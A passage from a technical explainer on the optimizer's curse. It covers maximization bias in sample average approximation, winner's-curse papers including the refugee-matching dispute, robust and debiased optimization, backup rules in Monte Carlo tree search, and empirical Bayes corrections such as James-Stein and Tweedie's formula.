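Let F(x, ξ) be the profit from plan x if the uncertain conditions, such as demand, turn out to be ξ. The planner wants the plan with the highest expected profit but doesn't know the expectation. Sample average approximation replaces it with the average over n independent observations,

(F(x, ξ1) + … + F(x, ξn)) / n,

and picks the plan that maximizes this average.

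Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved two facts about the result in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*. They wrote about minimizing costs, so the signs are reversed here. First, the highest sample average is, on average, at least as large as the best plan's true expected profit. The proof is the same as for a short list.

Second, the bias never grows as the sample grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 observations in turn gives n + 1 samples of size n. Any plan's average profit on the full sample equals the mean of its average profits on these smaller samples. Because each smaller sample can have its own best plan, the highest average profit on the full sample is at most the mean of the highest average profits on the smaller ones. Taking expectations gives the result. Neither proof requires a finite set of plans or a smooth profit function.

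Mak and colleagues put this bias to use. The optimized sample value is too good on average, and any given plan's value on fresh data is on average no better than the best plan's, so the best attainable value lies between these two averages. In one test problem, a telecoms network with 86 random demands, the optimized cost on samples of 1,000 scenarios averaged 9.22, while a candidate plan cost an average of 9.98 on 100,000 fresh scenarios. With 95% confidence, that plan cost at most 1.09 more than the best one. The method works because the researchers could simulate as many fresh scenarios as they liked, which a company with a fixed set of sales records can't do.

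### A stocking example

A kiosk buys a magazine for €1 and sells it for €2, and unsold copies are worthless. Daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Stocking q copies earns q − q²/100 on average, which peaks at €25 for 50 copies. The owner doesn't know this and picks the stock that would have earned the most over the past n days, which is the median of past demand. For odd n, the predicted profit averages 25 + 25/n and the true expected profit averages 25 − 25/(n+2).

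| Days of data | Predicted profit | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50.00 | €16.67 |
| 3 | €33.33 | €20.00 |
| 9 | €27.78 | €22.73 |
| 49 | €25.51 | €24.51 |

Two days of data give the same average prediction as three, so the bias doesn't shrink with every extra observation.

### Why counting the options doesn't help

If the kiosk can stock fractions of a copy, it has infinitely many options, yet the bias is only 25/n. Stocking 50 copies would have earned nearly the same as stocking 51 on every past day, so the estimates for the two options have nearly the same error. Adding more options between them therefore barely changes the bias.

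*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) illustrates the same point with separate projects. A planner can accept any subset of 100 projects, which gives about 10³⁰ possible plans. Fourteen projects are worth 1 each and the rest are worth −1. The planner has three measurements of each project, each with a variance of 2, and accepts every project whose average is positive. The logarithmic bound from the start of the report allows the best-looking plan to be overestimated by up to 96. But the plan's predicted value averages 18.4, only 4.4 above the best possible value of 14. Its true value averages 3.0, so most of the disappointment is regret.

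In smooth problems like the kiosk's, maximization bias and regret depend on the curvature of expected profit, how much the slope of profit varies between observations, and the sample size n. Suppose expected profit falls by κd²/2 when the plan is a distance d from the best one. In the sample, the slope at the best plan differs from zero by some error g. Optimizing therefore moves the plan by about g/κ, which raises the sample profit by g²/(2κ) and lowers the true profit by the same amount. If the slope has variance s² across single observations, g² averages s²/n, so maximization bias and regret are each about s²/(2κn). At the kiosk, an extra copy gains or loses €1 with equal chance, so s² is 1. Since κ is 1/50, the bias and regret are each about 25/n.

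When a plan sets several quantities, each adds to the bias. Suppose the owner has 49 days of data and sets a separate stock for each day of the week, although demand doesn't differ between them. Each stock is then estimated from only seven days of data, and the bias rises from €0.51 a day to €3.57. The bias thus depends on the number of quantities estimated relative to the number of observations.

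### An accurate model that predicts a false gain

So far, the estimated value of each plan has been right on average, but a fitted model's estimates need not be. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example without noise. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to a peak of y at dose t, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at dose 1. An analyst has unlimited data on randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's slope is (1+t)y/2, so the model recommends dose 1 and predicts a benefit of that size, although the true benefit at that dose is 0.

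When the benefit peaks at 100 at a dose of 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. It predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the recommended dose of 1, but the actual benefit there is zero, whereas the random doses had an average benefit of 50. The line's mean squared error is at most (1−t)y²/3, where t is the dose at the peak and y is the benefit there. Moving the peak closer to dose 1 therefore makes the error as small as one likes, but the line still predicts a large benefit at a dose that has none.

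More data wouldn't help, and neither would splitting the data, because both halves give the same line. The errors here average roughly zero across doses, not across repetitions of a study, and the optimization picks the dose with the largest error.

Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. With a single dose, an analyst could also see the drop on a graph. They argue that the danger is greater when a model has many inputs, because the model can be badly wrong about rare combinations and still be accurate on average.

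The second example shows that even a model of the right form can mislead. Nearly all past refugees went to town B, and very few to town A. A personal characteristic x, which averages zero, affects employment equally in both towns, with a slope of b. The data contain little evidence on whether x matters in both towns or only in B, and ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, splits the effect equally between the two explanations. The model then recommends A for people with negative x and predicts an average gain of about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. This error would disappear with enough people in both towns, so the proof makes placements in A rarer as the data grow.

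### The refugee-matching dispute

To see how common such forecasts are, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. They found 55, of which 53 used a model to estimate the improvement. Of those 53, 35 used the exact model they had used to choose the decision. The search didn't measure how many of the improvements were false.

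They then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 US locations. Employment depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited some people better than others. With every location full, no reassignment could raise total expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. Gradient-boosted trees, which Bansak and others used in an influential 2018 study of refugee matching, predicted a gain of around 60%, though the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Two other kinds of model had smaller biases, but the ranking of the three changed in other versions of the simulation.

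Inverse probability weighting can check the forecast without an outcome model. It uses only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. If past placements were random with known probabilities, the estimate on held-out data is free of the curse. But if placements were spread evenly over 43 locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match the algorithm's choice. Bastani and colleagues regard such "medium data" as the most dangerous case, because there is enough data to fit a convincing model but not enough to refute its forecast.

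The 2018 team responded with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The original model-based gain was 13.2 percentage points, over an employment rate of 33.7%. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A version that also uses the model's predictions to reduce noise gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. When the team pooled the smallest locations, the same two methods gave 17.7 and 14.6 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

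Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. They suggest that their models may have understated the benefit of a good match by pulling predictions too far towards the middle. Their estimates make it less likely that the whole gain was false, but most of the intervals are wide enough to include half the original figure. The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the real assignments ineffective.

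### Choosing a plan that a test can confirm

If held-out tests are often too noisy, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes choosing a policy that is easier to test. The method considers a policy's expected gain over the existing policy and its expected z-score, which is that gain divided by the standard error of its estimate in the later test. It computes the policies for which neither can rise without lowering the other, and the decision-maker picks one. The optimization does not use the test outcomes, so the test remains valid even if the model used to choose the policy is poor.

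The test estimates the gain as the average of Y·(W − 1), where Y is a person's outcome and W is the new probability of the treatment that person received, divided by the old one. If the policy leaves someone's probabilities unchanged, W is 1, so that person adds no noise.

Suppose a coin toss decided who was treated in the past, and the test data contain two groups of 50 people. In both groups treatment raises the average outcome from −½ to ½, but outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 5 in the second.

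| Policy | Expected gain per person | Expected z-score | Chance of passing a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Treat all of the first group and 52% of the second | 0.26 | 3.6 | 97% |

The second policy has the highest possible expected z-score, but it gives up almost half the gain. It also assigns treatment partly by lottery, which patients or officials may not accept.

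The example also shows a surprising result from the paper, that more data can make the policy with the largest gain harder to confirm. With the first group alone, treating everyone would have an expected z-score of 3.5. Adding 50 people with noisier outcomes lowers it to 1.4, while the best attainable z-score rises slightly.

### Robust optimization

Robust optimization instead makes the forecast deliberately cautious. The planner defines an uncertainty set, which contains the parameter values that seem consistent with the data, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. In the 100-project example, the set might allow each true value to be up to one standard error (0.82) from its estimate. The planner then accepts only projects whose estimates exceed 0.82.

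| Rule | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every positive estimate | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| Allow for one standard error | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Allow for two standard errors | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The true value more than doubles when the rule allows for one standard error, because most of the projects are bad and the stricter rule keeps them out. Allowing for two standard errors also rejects most of the good projects. If 86 projects were good and 14 bad, even allowing for one standard error would lower the true value from 75 to 50.

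One way to make robust plans less cautious is to exclude implausibly good possibilities. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) describes a company that earns $21 per customer from a store's best past product range and doubts that any other range could earn much more. The company can remove from the uncertainty set every model of customer behaviour in which another range does earn much more. The guarantees improve if the company's belief is right, but fail if it is wrong. Sturt calculates a plan's guarantee for every possible limit on the best attainable value, so the company doesn't have to commit to one limit.

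An uncertainty set also has to contain the truth. In the dose example, unlimited data determine the slope of the fitted line exactly, so a robust planner who considers only straight lines would still choose dose 1. In *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025) consider different weightings of the observed data instead of assuming a particular family of distributions. Their method returns a set of options, possibly more than one, that contains the best option with a chosen probability.

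### Subtracting the excess

Gupta and colleagues keep the plan but correct its predicted value. They use the fact that the expected excess equals the noise level, σ, times the rate at which the plan's expected predicted value rises with σ. Each estimate can be written as its true value plus σ times a standardized error. If σ rises slightly, the current plan's predicted value changes in proportion to the errors in the estimates it relies on. The plan may also change, but this has no first-order effect because the plan was already optimal.

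To estimate the rate, they add enough random noise to one estimate to raise its standard deviation from σ to σ + h, then calculate the average rise in the optimized value. Multiplying this rise by σ/h gives the deduction for that estimate. In the 100-project example with h = 0.1, a project with an estimate of 0.5 has a deduction of 0.19. So does a rejected project with an estimate of −0.5, because projects like it are sometimes selected by luck. Across all the projects, the corrected prediction averages 2.95, close to the plan's true value of 2.97.

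Leave-one-out cross-validation, which builds each plan on two measurements per project and tests it on the third, gives −1.86 instead. That is nearly right for plans based on two measurements, but it wrongly makes the actual plan, which uses all three, look worse than doing nothing.

A smaller h leaves less bias after the correction but makes the result more variable. The same trade-off arises in estimating the mean of a single chosen option. The correction works best when a plan has many parts whose errors average out. It requires a linear objective, a known noise level and roughly normal, unbiased estimates.

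In *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), Iyengar, Lam and Wang derive a correction for more general objectives. It generalizes Akaike's information criterion, which penalizes statistical models for their number of fitted parameters. They tested it by choosing how cautious to make a robust plan for a portfolio of 40 assets, using 100 observations. The uncorrected average was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation too pessimistic, but the corrected estimate identified the best setting. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly but required solving 100 more optimization problems. The new correction needs only one solution, but the planner must be able to describe mathematically how the plan and its objective value respond to the data.

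## Maximum or average: valuing nodes in tree search, from 2006

The value of a position in Go depends on the moves that follow it. A move that looks weak may have a strong follow-up, so a program can't value the position by scoring each move once. Monte Carlo tree search, which took its modern form in 2006, instead plays many simulated games from the current position. It stores their opening moves in a tree, where each node is a position and each branch is a move. A simulated game has four steps:

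1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, usually preferring moves with high estimates but sometimes trying others.
2. Expansion: when the game leaves the tree, the program adds the new position as a node.
3. Simulation: the program plays on from there, with random or simple moves, until the game ends.
4. Backup: the program uses the result to update the value of every node the game passed through.

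When time runs out, the program plays the move that now looks best.

The backup step can value a node by the average result of all the simulations that passed through it, or by the value of its best-looking child. With perfect play, a node is worth as much as its best child, so the second method is the maximum estimator and tends to be too high. The average tends to be too low because it includes simulations of moves that a good player would avoid.

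### How the errors grow with depth

Suppose two moves each win half the time, and the program has simulated each one 10 times. The higher of the two observed win rates is 0.59 on average, while the win rate over all 20 games averages 0.50, the correct value. Now suppose one move wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. With equal visits, the overall win rate averages 0.50, although a player who picks the better move wins 80% of the time. The maximum averages 0.80, the correct value, because the better move almost always has the higher observed win rate after 10 simulations of each.

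Both errors grow when one player makes several choices in a row, as in a puzzle. The table assumes two options at each choice and 10 simulations of every complete line of play. In the first pair of columns, every line wins half the time. In the second pair, one line wins 80% of the time and the others win 20%.

| Choices in a row | All lines equal (true value 0.50): maximum | Average | One good line (true value 0.80): maximum | Average |
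|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

As trees get deeper, the maximum gets worse because more lines can look good by luck, and the average gets worse because a smaller share of the simulations follows the good line. In the decision trees that Rogard, Gelman and Lu studied, chance events come between the choices, so the overestimate doesn't build up this way.

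In a two-player game the errors partly cancel, because the opponent picks the line with the lowest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too low. If each player has one choice between two equally good moves, the maximizing rule gives 0.48 instead of 0.66. Averaging also errs in the other direction, because it assumes the opponent will make mistakes.

### Coulom's comparison in Go

In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom measured these errors in Crazy Stone, his program for 9×9 Go. He took 1,500 positions from games the program had played against itself and ran 524,288 simulations from each. Each time the number of simulations doubled, he compared the values from several backup rules with the value his own mixed rule gave after twice as many simulations.

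The table gives the mean error in points of the final score, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 (6.4) | +37.0 (41.7) | −1.4 (5.3) |
| 1,024 | −4.9 (6.3) | +7.9 (9.5) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 8,192 | −0.6 (2.2) | +1.5 (2.8) | +0.3 (1.9) |
| 65,536 | −0.5 (2.0) | +0.2 (1.8) | 0.0 (1.7) |
| 262,144 | −0.6 (1.9) | +0.3 (1.5) | 0.0 (1.4) |

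The 37-point error is large on a board with 81 points. After 128 simulations, many legal moves had probably been tried only once or twice, so the best-looking move was mostly the luckiest. The average was more accurate than the maximum up to 32,768 simulations, and less accurate after that.

Coulom also tried using the value of the most-simulated move, which he called the "robust max". This avoids relying on a high score from only a few games, but the estimate was still 35 points too high after 128 simulations.

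The mixed rule combines the best-looking move's value with the node's average. It weights the move's value by the number of simulations that move has had. On a 9×9 board, the average counts as 162 simulations at first, and as one-eighth of the node's total once that total passes 1,296. Suppose a node has had 200 simulations with an average of 4 points, and its best move has had 60 with an average of 10. The rule gives

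(60 × 10 + 162 × 4) / (60 + 162) = 5.6.

If the node later has 10,000 simulations averaging 8 points, of which 8,000 went to a move worth 10, the rule gives 9.7. If a different move has had more simulations than the best-looking one, the rule uses that move instead, provided its value is above the average.

This is a form of shrinkage, like Smith and Winkler's correction, with the node's average as the prior mean. But Coulom found the formula by trial and error rather than deriving it from a model of the noise. He tuned it so that its estimates matched those from twice as many simulations, then used it to supply the "true" values in the comparison. The near-zero errors in the last column therefore partly reflect how he built the test, and they don't show that the rule gives the value under perfect play.

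Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad. It also won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, but the two differed in so many ways that the win rate doesn't isolate the effect of the backup rule.

### Why UCT can average

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, also published in 2006, kept the plain average and changed how the program selects moves. Their algorithm, UCT, picks the move with the highest

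estimated value + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the program has tried that move there. The second term is large for moves with few trials, so the program never abandons a move completely. But a move that keeps doing badly gets fewer and fewer of the visits.

If the estimates for the two moves that win 80% and 20% of the time were exact, the worse move would get about 11 of the first 100 visits, 27 of the first 1,000 and 45 of the first 10,000. The node's average at those points would be 0.73, 0.78 and 0.797. With equal visits it would stay at 0.50. In general, visits to an inferior move grow in proportion to ln N, so their share of the N visits shrinks like (ln N)/N, and so does the error they cause. A move that is only slightly worse gets more visits, but each one lowers the average by less.

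Kocsis and Szepesvári tested this on random game trees, in which each move has a hidden value and the sum along the path decides the winner. They compared UCT with two methods that tried moves uniformly at random. One averaged the results, and the other backed up the best child's value for whichever player was to move. Averaging stopped improving while it still often picked the wrong move. Maximizing would eventually have found the right move, but it made even more mistakes than averaging within the simulations they ran. UCT's failure rate fell towards zero after it had examined about as many positions as a conventional exhaustive search needed.

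*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) describes a gap in the original proof that UCT converges. As the program changes its choices lower in the tree, the results arriving at a higher node drift. The logarithmic term in the UCT formula relies on large deviations in these results becoming exponentially rare, but they may become rare only at a polynomial rate. Devavrat Shah and others repaired the argument with their algorithm Fixed-Depth-MCTS, which replaces the logarithm with a power of the number of visits. The error in its estimate of the root's value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations.

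Convergence can also be very slow when a promising line begins with a move that looks bad, because the program rarely visits it. Li and Lim (2020), in *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search*, note that averaging can delay convergence especially in two-player trees, since a node's average still includes results from before the program found the best reply.

### Sparse sampling

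Taking the maximum can also work, given enough samples. Kocsis and Szepesvári describe sparse sampling, an older planning method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng for problems in which chance affects the outcome of each action. From every state, the program tries every action the same number of times and records the resulting states, down to a fixed depth. It then works upwards, valuing each action at the average over its sampled outcomes and each state at the maximum over its actions.

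If every action has enough samples, all the errors are probably small, and so is the amount by which the maximum is too high at each level. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many states the problem has.

The size of the tree depends heavily on its depth. With five actions, ten samples of each and a depth of four, the tree has 50⁴, or about 6 million, states at the bottom. Taking four times as many samples per action roughly halves the overestimate at each level, but makes the tree 256 times as large. Kocsis and Szepesvári designed UCT partly to avoid taking so many samples of bad actions.

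### Separating exploration from estimation

Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, argued that UCT pursues the wrong goal. Its selection formula comes from problems in which every trial of a bad action loses reward. In a simulator, bad trials use only computing time, so the program should minimize the regret of the action it finally recommends, called simple regret. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) also argues that a program judged by simple regret can explore more.

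For a single choice, trying all actions equally often and recommending the one with the best average makes regret fall exponentially with the number of trials, while UCT's selection rule guarantees only a polynomial decline. Tree search is harder because, at each node below the root, the program must both find the best action and estimate its value, which is used to value the node above. UCT uses the same simulations for both tasks. Feldman and Domshlak cite a proof that, as a result, the number of simulations needed before UCT's guarantees become meaningful can grow faster than exponentially with depth.

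Their algorithm, BRUE, splits each simulation at a switching point. The program picks actions uniformly at random until that point, then follows the actions that earlier simulations rated highest. The result updates only the estimate at the switching point, which the program moves through all the depths in turn (*Monte-Carlo Planning*, 2013). BRUE's regret falls exponentially.

The method resembles a double estimator because earlier simulations choose the later actions and a new simulation values them. Each new result is therefore, if anything, too low on average. Old results from poorer choices remain in the average, so Feldman and Domshlak also offer a version that gradually discards them. At the root, however, the highest final estimate is still the maximum of several noisy estimates, so using it as a forecast still leads to the optimizer's curse.

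### Which rule works in which problem

Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compared backup rules on 12 problems from an international planning competition. One of their rules moves gradually from the maximum to the average. As a result travels up the tree, each node passes on

(1 − λ) × highest action estimate + λ × result received.

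Setting λ to 1 gives the average, and setting it to 0 gives the maximum. The program ran 10,000 simulations before each of 40 actions, and the researchers repeated every test 1,000 times.

Some setting of λ below 1 significantly beat the average in four of the 12 problems. In a problem about running elevators, the maximum scored −84 and the average −110. In another, about driving with a risk of flat tyres, the best setting was 0.7, which scored 66, compared with 41 for the average. The researchers reported the best λ for each problem after seeing all the scores, so the winning scores are slightly inflated, but gains this large are unlikely to be luck.

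The program tried actions equally often in these tests, so the average couldn't improve as visits concentrated on better actions. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because averaging did no better in the elevator problem with UCT's selection rule. In a reconnaissance problem, averaging with that rule still did worse than a mixed backup that used equal visits.

To find out why the best rule varied, Khandelwal and colleagues built a 9×9 grid in which an agent earned 100 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every other step. They then added dead ends that stopped the attempt with a reward of 0.

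| Dead ends | Average (λ = 1) | λ = 0.4 | Maximum (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 15 | −2.2 | 24.1 | 31.8 |

Without dead ends, many routes led to the goal, and averaging over them gave the most reliable estimates. With only three dead ends, failed attempts outweighed the few successful ones in the average, and the agent's reward fell sharply. The maximum kept the value of a good route even if most attempts near it failed. As in the two small cases above, the average does well when most continuations are about equally good, and badly when one good line is hidden among many bad ones.

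### Power means

Another compromise adjusts the average itself. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed valuing a node by the power mean of its actions' estimates,

V = (Σ (n(a)/N) · Q(a)^p)^(1/p),

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, n(a) is its number of visits and N is the total. With p = 1 this is the average. Higher powers give more influence to large estimates, and as p grows without limit the result approaches the maximum. The following figures are for the two small cases, with 10 simulations of each move.

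| Backup | Both moves win 50% (true value 0.50) | Moves win 80% and 20% (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, p = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = 2 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| p = 10 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The estimates have to be non-negative, so the program first rescales rewards, for example to lie between 0 and 1. A power that works well on one scale may give values too close to the average on another. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the problem, but with p = 10 and values of exactly 0.8 and 0.2, it raises the power mean by only 0.94 rather than 1.

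In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Using either the average or the maximum to value nodes, it reached the goal in 69% of attempts with 262,144 simulations per step. Using a power mean with an exponent of 2.2 raised this to 81%. In PocMan, a maze game in which the player sees only its surroundings, the maximum scored about 15 regardless of the number of simulations. With the most simulations, the average scored 32 and a power mean with an exponent of 10 scored 53. MENTS, a rival method that replaces the maximum with a smoothed version, did much better than the power mean in PocMan when there were few simulations.

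The 2019 paper claimed convergence for every finite p, but its proof had the same gap as UCT's. The 2024 paper by Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann closed the gap with Shah's type of selection formula, assuming a fixed depth and a single best action. The estimate's error again shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so the power mean's worst-case guarantee is no better than the average's. Any advantage of the power mean is in how it performs with limited simulations.

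Two papers from September 2026 extend the method. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies it to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. In *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) let different routes to the same state share one node and its simulations. They prove the same 1/√n rate for any fixed finite p, provided the routes have equal length. If the program also merges visits at different depths, it mixes values with different numbers of steps left, which can add a bias that more simulations don't remove.

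### When a learned model scores the leaves

These guarantees apply to noise that more simulations can average out. Many programs skip the simulated game and use a neural network to score the new position. As the 2024 paper notes, the network returns the same score every time. Repeated visits therefore can't reduce its error, and the search converges to the value that would be right if the network's scores were right. Errors deep in the tree have little effect on the root's value if later rewards count for less, but otherwise they can reach the root at full size.

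A search over a language model's reasoning steps can be a tree search in which each node is a partial solution, each branch is a possible next step, and a learned scorer rates how promising each partial solution is. Suppose the search compares eight partial solutions that are equally likely to lead to a correct answer, and the scorer's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum is then 0.14 too high on average from the first comparison. Under UCT, the average starts out unbiased but rises towards the same inflated value as visits concentrate on the solution with the highest score. In this case, the choice between maximum and average affects how quickly the overestimate develops, but not its final size. Reducing it requires new information about the chosen solution, such as the result of completing it and checking the answer.

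## Empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula as corrections, 1956 to 2011 and after

Smith and Winkler's correction needs a prior, and the estimates themselves can supply one if there are enough of them. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, a name Herbert Robbins introduced in a 1956 paper.

### James and Stein

Also in 1956, Charles Stein proved that taking each estimate at face value is not the most accurate way to estimate three or more normal means together. He and Willard James published an explicit alternative in 1961. A common version, for four or more options, pulls every estimate towards the average. Let x̄ be the average of the n estimates, σ² the error variance, and S the sum of the squared distances of the estimates from x̄. Then

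corrected estimate = x̄ + (1 − (n−3)σ²/S) · (x(i) − x̄).

For independent normal errors, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. With ten equally good options, the total falls from 10σ² to 3σ².

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later explained the rule in Bayesian terms. If the true values have a normal prior with variance τ², the known-prior formula puts a weight of σ²/(τ² + σ²) on the prior mean. The estimates vary around that mean with variance τ² + σ², and (n−3)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(τ² + σ²). The James-Stein rule is therefore the known-prior formula with the prior's mean and spread estimated from the data.

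If the estimates are very close together, the factor multiplying (x(i) − x̄) becomes negative, which would reverse their order. The "positive-part" version sets the factor to zero instead. With ten equally good options and σ = 1, this reduces the winner's average excess from 1.54 to 0.39. With a hundred, it reduces the excess from 2.51 to under 0.2, because the prior can be estimated more accurately from the spread of a hundred estimates than from the spread of ten.

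The guarantee covers the group's total error, not the error of its best member. Suppose nine options are worth 0, one is worth 5, and σ is 1. The rule then underestimates the best option by about 1 on average, because it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion.

A genetic study of the skin disease psoriasis shows how much the right proportional correction can vary. Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, list ten genetic variants that the study had linked to the disease, with their odds ratios there and in a larger replication. (An odds ratio of 1 means that a variant makes no difference.) All ten odds ratios were lower in the replication. The odds ratio for the strongest result, 15 standard errors from zero, fell from 2.79 to 2.64, a drop of 5% on the logarithmic scale that such studies use for estimation. For a result 4 standard errors from zero, it fell from 1.37 to 1.09, a drop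 of 73% on the same scale.

### Tweedie's formula

Also in 1956, Robbins reported a more flexible correction, which he credited to correspondence with Maurice Tweedie. However, *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (Hayashi, 2025) cites a finding by Koenker and Gu that Dyson had introduced it in 1926.

Let g(v) be the unknown density of the true values and φ the density of the normal errors, with known variance σ². The density of all the estimates is

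f(x) = ∫ g(v) · φ(x − v) dv.

Differentiating the normal density with respect to x multiplies it by (v − x)/σ², so

f′(x) = ∫ ((v − x)/σ²) · g(v) · φ(x − v) dv.

By Bayes' rule, g(v)·φ(x − v)/f(x) is the posterior density of v given x. Dividing both sides by f(x) therefore turns the right-hand side into the posterior mean minus x, all divided by σ². Rearranging gives

posterior mean = x + σ² · f′(x)/f(x),

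where f′(x)/f(x) is the slope of log f at x.

The prior no longer appears in the formula, so knowing the density of the estimates is enough. Above the main group of options, this density falls as x rises, so the formula lowers the estimate. An option with an estimate of x in this range is more likely to be one of the many slightly worse options that had good luck than one of the few slightly better ones that had bad luck.

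Tweedie's formula agrees with the known-prior formula when the prior is normal with mean 0 and the same variance, σ², as the errors. The estimates are then normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ², so the slope of their log density at x is −x/(2σ²). Multiplying this slope by σ² and adding it to x gives a posterior mean of x/2, which is also what the known-prior formula gives.

Robbins had a similar formula for counts. If accidents at each road junction follow a Poisson distribution, the expected number next year at a junction with x accidents this year is (x + 1)·f(x + 1)/f(x), where f(x) is the share of junctions with x accidents this year. Suppose 100 junctions had two accidents and 36 had three. The expected number next year at each junction that had two is then 3 × 36/100, or 1.08, even if nobody makes the junction safer.

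### Efron's procedure and its limits

Efron turned the formula into a practical method in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). It has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the estimates into narrow bins and count the estimates in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts, for example a fifth-degree polynomial, by Poisson regression.
3. Calculate the slope of the curve at each estimate.
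4. Add σ² times that slope to the estimate.

If the curve is a second-degree polynomial, its slope changes linearly, and the method shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion, much as the James-Stein rule does. A higher-degree polynomial lets the proportion vary.

In one of Efron's examples, 5,000 true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. Most options are worth little and a few are worth much more. The table compares the exact posterior mean under this prior with the posterior mean under a normal prior that has the same mean and variance.

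| Estimate | Exact posterior mean | Posterior mean under a normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 7.00 | 4.50 |

The top 100 estimates average about 5.4, while the true values of those options average about 4.4. The normal prior would lower the average estimate to 3.2, replacing an overestimate of 1.0 with an underestimate of 1.2. Efron tested his method on 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 options each, using a fifth-degree polynomial, and it removed most of the selection bias. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, reproduces the results for the 20 largest and 20 smallest estimates in each data set.

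The correction works less well at the very top, where few estimates determine the slope. In the example with 5,000 options, about 95 estimates fall between 4 and 5, and 35 between 5 and 6. A slope calculated from those two counts would have a standard error of about 0.2, while the correction is 1. Between 6 and 7 there are only about 13 estimates, and between 7 and 8 about 5, which raises the standard error to more than 0.5. Fitting one curve to all the bins makes the slope less noisy, but the curve's shape at the top then depends partly on the many mediocre options. According to Hayashi, Efron noted that the method is not very accurate at extremes such as the 99.9th percentile.

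Efron also discussed "relevance", the question of which options belong in the same group. Suppose a company tests 950 minor changes to its website, whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and 50 complete redesigns, whose true values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Both distributions are normal, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the company puts all the options in one group, an option with an estimate of 3 has a posterior mean of 1.6. If it uses two groups, the posterior mean is 0.6 for a minor change and 2.5 for a redesign. The pooled figure is right on average for options with that estimate, but too high for the minor changes and too low for the redesigns. Separate groups are more relevant, but 50 redesigns may be too few to estimate the distribution of their true values.

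The group must also include options with poor results. In *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2021) plot more than a million published medical results, each divided by its standard error. Strikingly few fall between −2 and 2, which they attribute to selective reporting. The density of published results therefore rises steeply just below 2, so Tweedie's formula would raise an estimate there instead of lowering it.

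### Modelling the estimates or the prior

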